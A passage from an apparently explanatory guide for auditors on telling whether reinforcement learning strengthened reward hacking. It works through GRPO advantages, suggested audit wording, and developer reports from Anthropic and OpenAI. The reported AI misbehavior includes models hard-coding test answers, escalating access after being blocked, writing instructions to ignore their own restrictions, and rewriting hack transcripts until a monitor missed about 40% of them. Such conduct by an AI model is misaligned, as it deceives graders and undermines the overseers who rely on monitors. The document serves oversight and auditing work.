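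Comparing rewards only within the same prompt fixes this problem, but not the one Gupta found, where GRPO's scaling favours the action with the lower average reward on a single prompt. The claim "Training did not incentivize hacking" can therefore be true of the average rewards even when the updates reinforced hacking, so an auditor should say which they checked.

### Findings about the sampled hacks

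The auditor can assign each labelled hack one of five findings. The example sentences below describe a hypothetical GRPO run with rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded and upweighted | A high final reward, a positive advantage, and a record that the trainer used the rollout | "In steps 200–240, 930 hacks earned full reward. All had positive advantages, averaging +1.1, and contributed to the update." |
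| Rewarded but not upweighted | A high final reward, and either an advantage of zero or below or a record that the trainer dropped, masked or clipped the rollout | "Another 210 hacks earned full reward, but so did every other rollout in their groups, so their advantages were zero." |
| Penalized but upweighted | The reward before and after the penalty, a positive advantage, and a record that the trainer used the rollout | "The developer cut the reward of 45 caught hacks from 1 to 0.3, but all 45 were still above their group's mean and contributed to the update." |
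| Penalized and pushed down | The same records, with a negative advantage | "The developer gave 80 caught hacks a reward of −1. All had negative advantages and contributed to the update." |
| Undetermined | A note of which record is missing or which label is in doubt | "Another 35 hacks earned full reward, but the log lacks the rest of their groups, so we cannot tell whether training upweighted them." |

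Under PPO, the table gives the advantage at the token where the policy committed to the hack. A penalized hack can have an advantage of zero, and the auditor should report such a hack as "penalized, no push" rather than as pushed down.

Most runs will contain several kinds of hack, so the auditor should report both the count for each finding and the sum of the advantages. Counts alone can mislead because the push towards one uncaught hack can outweigh the push against nine caught ones.

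Doubtful flags can also make a finding undetermined. False flags can reverse the sign of an average advantage, so the auditor shouldn't report a direction unless someone has checked a sample of the flags.

### The claim about the behavior

A separate sentence should say whether the policy became more likely to hack, because the findings above describe only the push on sampled rollouts. Depending on the evidence, the auditor could write:

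- "On the same 500 held-out problems, hacking rose from 2% of responses at step 200 to 9% at step 240."
- "We reran these steps in six pairs. In every pair, hacking ended higher in the run that rewarded hacks than in the run that gave them the failure reward."
- "We found no hacks in 2,000 independent responses at either checkpoint, so each rate is probably below 0.15%."

The first sentence reports a change during training, and the second gives good evidence that rewarding hacks caused it. The third is compatible with a large relative increase. If hacking had grown tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 would still contain no hacks about one time in seven. An auditor shouldn't shorten the third sentence to "training did not strengthen hacking", especially since some of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked in almost no responses before GRPO and in over 80% afterwards.

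If every sampled hack had a negative advantage but hacking still became more common, the auditor should report both results and advise the developer to examine the rollouts without hacks.

### Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited set of customers, distinguishes misbehavior that training directly incentivized from misbehavior with other origins. An example of the direct kind is a model that learns to hard-code test answers during reinforcement learning and then does so for users. Rewarded misbehavior can also generalize into a different kind. Other problems may come from pretraining, from training data that looks harmless item by item, or from a model that hides its reasoning.

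Anthropic expects the first two kinds to leave signs in the training environments or the training data, so it reviews environments for possible hacks before training and monitors episodes during reinforcement learning. The review found many problems, which Anthropic fixed, but it missed some environments that then went into training. Anthropic has not quantified how effective the review is.

Anthropic tested a key component of the monitoring on realistic hacks. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue. The hacks it missed included some that complete only the graded part of a task, and one where the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite hack transcripts to make them harder to detect. No hack fell below the severity threshold after a single rewrite, but about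 40% did when Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning.

From these figures, an auditor can judge how well Anthropic labels hacks. Anthropic saw some reward hacking similar to what it had seen in earlier runs, and believes it has "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects. Section 5.2 of the report describes the hacks only in words, without hack rates, rewards or advantages, and Anthropic redacted some of the text. It refers to section 4.2.2.1 of the model's system card for the monitoring results. According to its summary of those results, the model escalated its access after being blocked in some cases, and Anthropic saw no clear deceptive or very surprising actions except ones roughly aimed at solving the task.

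This evidence shows that hacks occurred and some succeeded, but not whether training upweighted them. Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions in internal use. Anthropic attributes these actions mainly to accidental misgeneralization, but thinks that direct incentives may have contributed, because similar behaviors had led to successful hacks. The attribution to misgeneralization could well be right, but a small number of successful hacks would not be enough to show it. If those hacks were the only passes in their groups, each could have received the largest advantage that GRPO allows. (Anthropic doesn't say in this section which algorithm it used.) Checking the advantages would help to test Anthropic's explanation, but rerunning training without the successful hacks would be a better test.

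Anthropic also added environments that penalize privilege escalation and destructive workarounds but give no reward for completing the task. This makes the effect of a penalty easier to predict. If every violation gets the same penalty, a GRPO rollout that commits one can't score above its group's mean, so its advantage is negative or zero. An auditor could then determine the sign of the advantage from the group's raw rewards, without rescaling them.

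### OpenAI's guidelines and outside assessors

OpenAI's guidelines, as described in The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, call for developers to avoid positively reinforcing reward hacks. OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalize models that exploit their environments, and keeping tamper-proof transcripts.

"Avoid positively reinforcing" could refer to the reward, the advantage or the behavior. Developers should specify in the safety case which of the three they mean. Giving every caught hack the failure reward withholds credit for it, but hacking still grew when Li and colleagues did this in their main comparison. Tamper-proof transcripts would help an auditor label the hacks, but the auditor would also need tamper-proof reward records and a record of each rollout's group to calculate advantages.

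By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That month it also signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will test the claim that "training did not incentivize subversion".

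According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and available reasoning traces, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. If the rewards are final and cover whole groups, Apollo could use them and the trainer's settings to reconstruct GRPO advantages. It could separately query the checkpoints to test whether the reward hack became more common.

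OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Scaled advantages may be easier to publish than rewards. In a GRPO group with only passes and failures, the group size and pass count determine these advantages, so readers can't learn anything about the reward values or the task from them.

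Incident disclosures usually don't establish whether training strengthened a behavior. Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, a Russian news report, describes 27 cases in one OpenAI training run where a model added stray instructions to its own working summaries, some telling it to ignore its usual restrictions. OpenAI called such cases rare and said it had not used the run's results in the final model. It also cautioned that its disclosed incidents could not show an overall frequency because they came from different models and conditions. An auditor could report from this that the behavior occurred, but would need to know how those 27 rollouts scored against their baselines to say whether training upweighted it.

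### Bounding a weak training pressure

Sometimes the concern is a training pressure too weak to see in the rewards. OpenAI found that during some of its reinforcement learning, model graders could read the chain of thought (written reasoning) of the model they were scoring. A grader that marks down reasoning about misbehavior could teach the policy to omit it, which would deprive monitors of evidence. The affected graders scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake that affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes.

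OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and that a score for how easily the model could be monitored stayed fairly constant. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research mostly agrees that serious damage is unlikely, but points out that the comparison could have missed a small effect. For example, two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would hide an additional 1% disagreement caused by access to the reasoning.

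Redwood Research suggests measuring the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, and dividing it by the standard deviation of reward. It then assumes that the pressure scales linearly, so if the effect of the reasoning on reward has a standard deviation 10⁻⁴ times that of total reward, training on N rollouts changes the reasoning about as much as training on 10⁻⁴ × N rollouts where the reasoning accounts for all the variation in reward.

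The reward is R₀ + D, where D is the part caused by the grader seeing the reasoning and R₀ is the rest. To compute the advantage, the trainer subtracts the mean reward and divides by σ, the standard deviation of total reward, so D contributes (D − D̄)/σ. This contribution has a typical size of sd(D)/σ, compared with 1 if only D varied. R₀ adds noise, which averages out over many rollouts if it is unrelated to D.

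In Redwood Research's main scenario, 0.1% of the affected rollouts mention power-seeking goals, and the grader marks down only those. The affected rollouts are 1.5% of the run, so the marked-down ones are 1.5% × 0.1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ of it. The review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the 1% rate in its footnote about tokens. In a run of ten trillion tokens, the figure assumed in that footnote, the marked-down rollouts would contain about 150 million tokens at the 0.1% rate and 1.5 billion at the 1% rate.

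The share of affected rollouts that are penalized differs from the ratio of standard deviations. Suppose a run has ten million rollouts, and the affected graders score 150,000 of them and mark down 150 by one σ each. Among the affected rollouts, D has a standard deviation of √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.032σ. By the scaling rule, the pressure equals that of about 4,700 rollouts from a run where this penalty was the only source of variation. About five of those 4,700 would be penalized, with an advantage of −32 each, which gives the same total as 150 rollouts at −1. An auditor who multiplied 150,000 by 0.1% would get 150 and could easily mistake that for the equivalent number of rollouts, 4,700.

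Either number can matter if the run is large enough. Redwood Research thinks that even after multiplying by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the run could plausibly involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. With the corrected share, the run would have to be ten times larger for this to hold, and OpenAI keeps the size of its runs confidential, so outsiders can't check. OpenAI's own experiments are somewhat reassuring, because all but one applied this kind of pressure to more samples than any released model had received, and the properties they tested did not change. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, but suspects that rare mentions of misaligned goals could change at a different speed.

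The linear rule is also an approximation. Redwood Research expects it to hold for plain policy gradients with small learning rates and knows of no strong evidence against it. GRPO's scaling within groups can break it. If a group's rollouts would otherwise have tied, taking 0.01 off one rollout's score pushes that rollout down about as hard as taking off a whole point. An auditor who has both sets of scores should therefore recalculate each group's advantages with and without D, and use the overall ratio only when the groups are unavailable.

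The finding also depends on how much the auditor trusts the developer about evidence it hasn't shared. Redwood Research considers OpenAI's post very reasonable if readers assume the best about what it leaves out, but not convincing at all if they assume OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade. When evidence is missing, a suitable statement would be: "We found no effect on rewards, but our comparison could not detect disagreement below 1%, and the developer did not disclose the size of the run. We cannot rule out that training suppressed rare statements of this kind."

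### When reward and frequency are enough

Calculating advantages for every suspicious behavior would be a poor use of an auditor's time. If a hack earns full reward, the developer should fix the grader whatever the hack's advantage was. Anthropic's policy is to find and patch the root cause when it detects a hack, which requires the transcript and the score. With pass/fail rewards and no penalty, screening by raw reward also errs on the side of caution under GRPO, since the usual mistake is to investigate hacks from groups where every rollout passed and the advantage was zero. Those investigations take some staff time but may still uncover a faulty grader.

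The more serious mistake is to dismiss a hack because its final reward was low. Training may keep strengthening the behavior even though nearly every logged instance received a penalty, and the developer then continues the run or releases the model based on a false claim. Screening should therefore use the grader's score from before any penalty.

An auditor who relies on hack frequency can also look in the wrong part of the run. Suppose one environment has 60 groups of 16 in which every rollout is a rewarded hack, and another has 50 groups with a single hack each among honest failures. The first has 960 hacks, all with zero advantage. The second has 50 hacks whose advantages sum to +187.5. Frequency correctly shows that the policy hacks most in the first environment, but the current updates are reinforcing hacking in the second.

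Readers of published advantages may wrongly take "no positive advantages" to mean that training did not strengthen hacking. That error could be as serious as trusting the penalty. A developer can reasonably screen with raw scores and frequency, but a safety case that claims training did or did not strengthen a hack should report both the advantages and the change in the hack rate.
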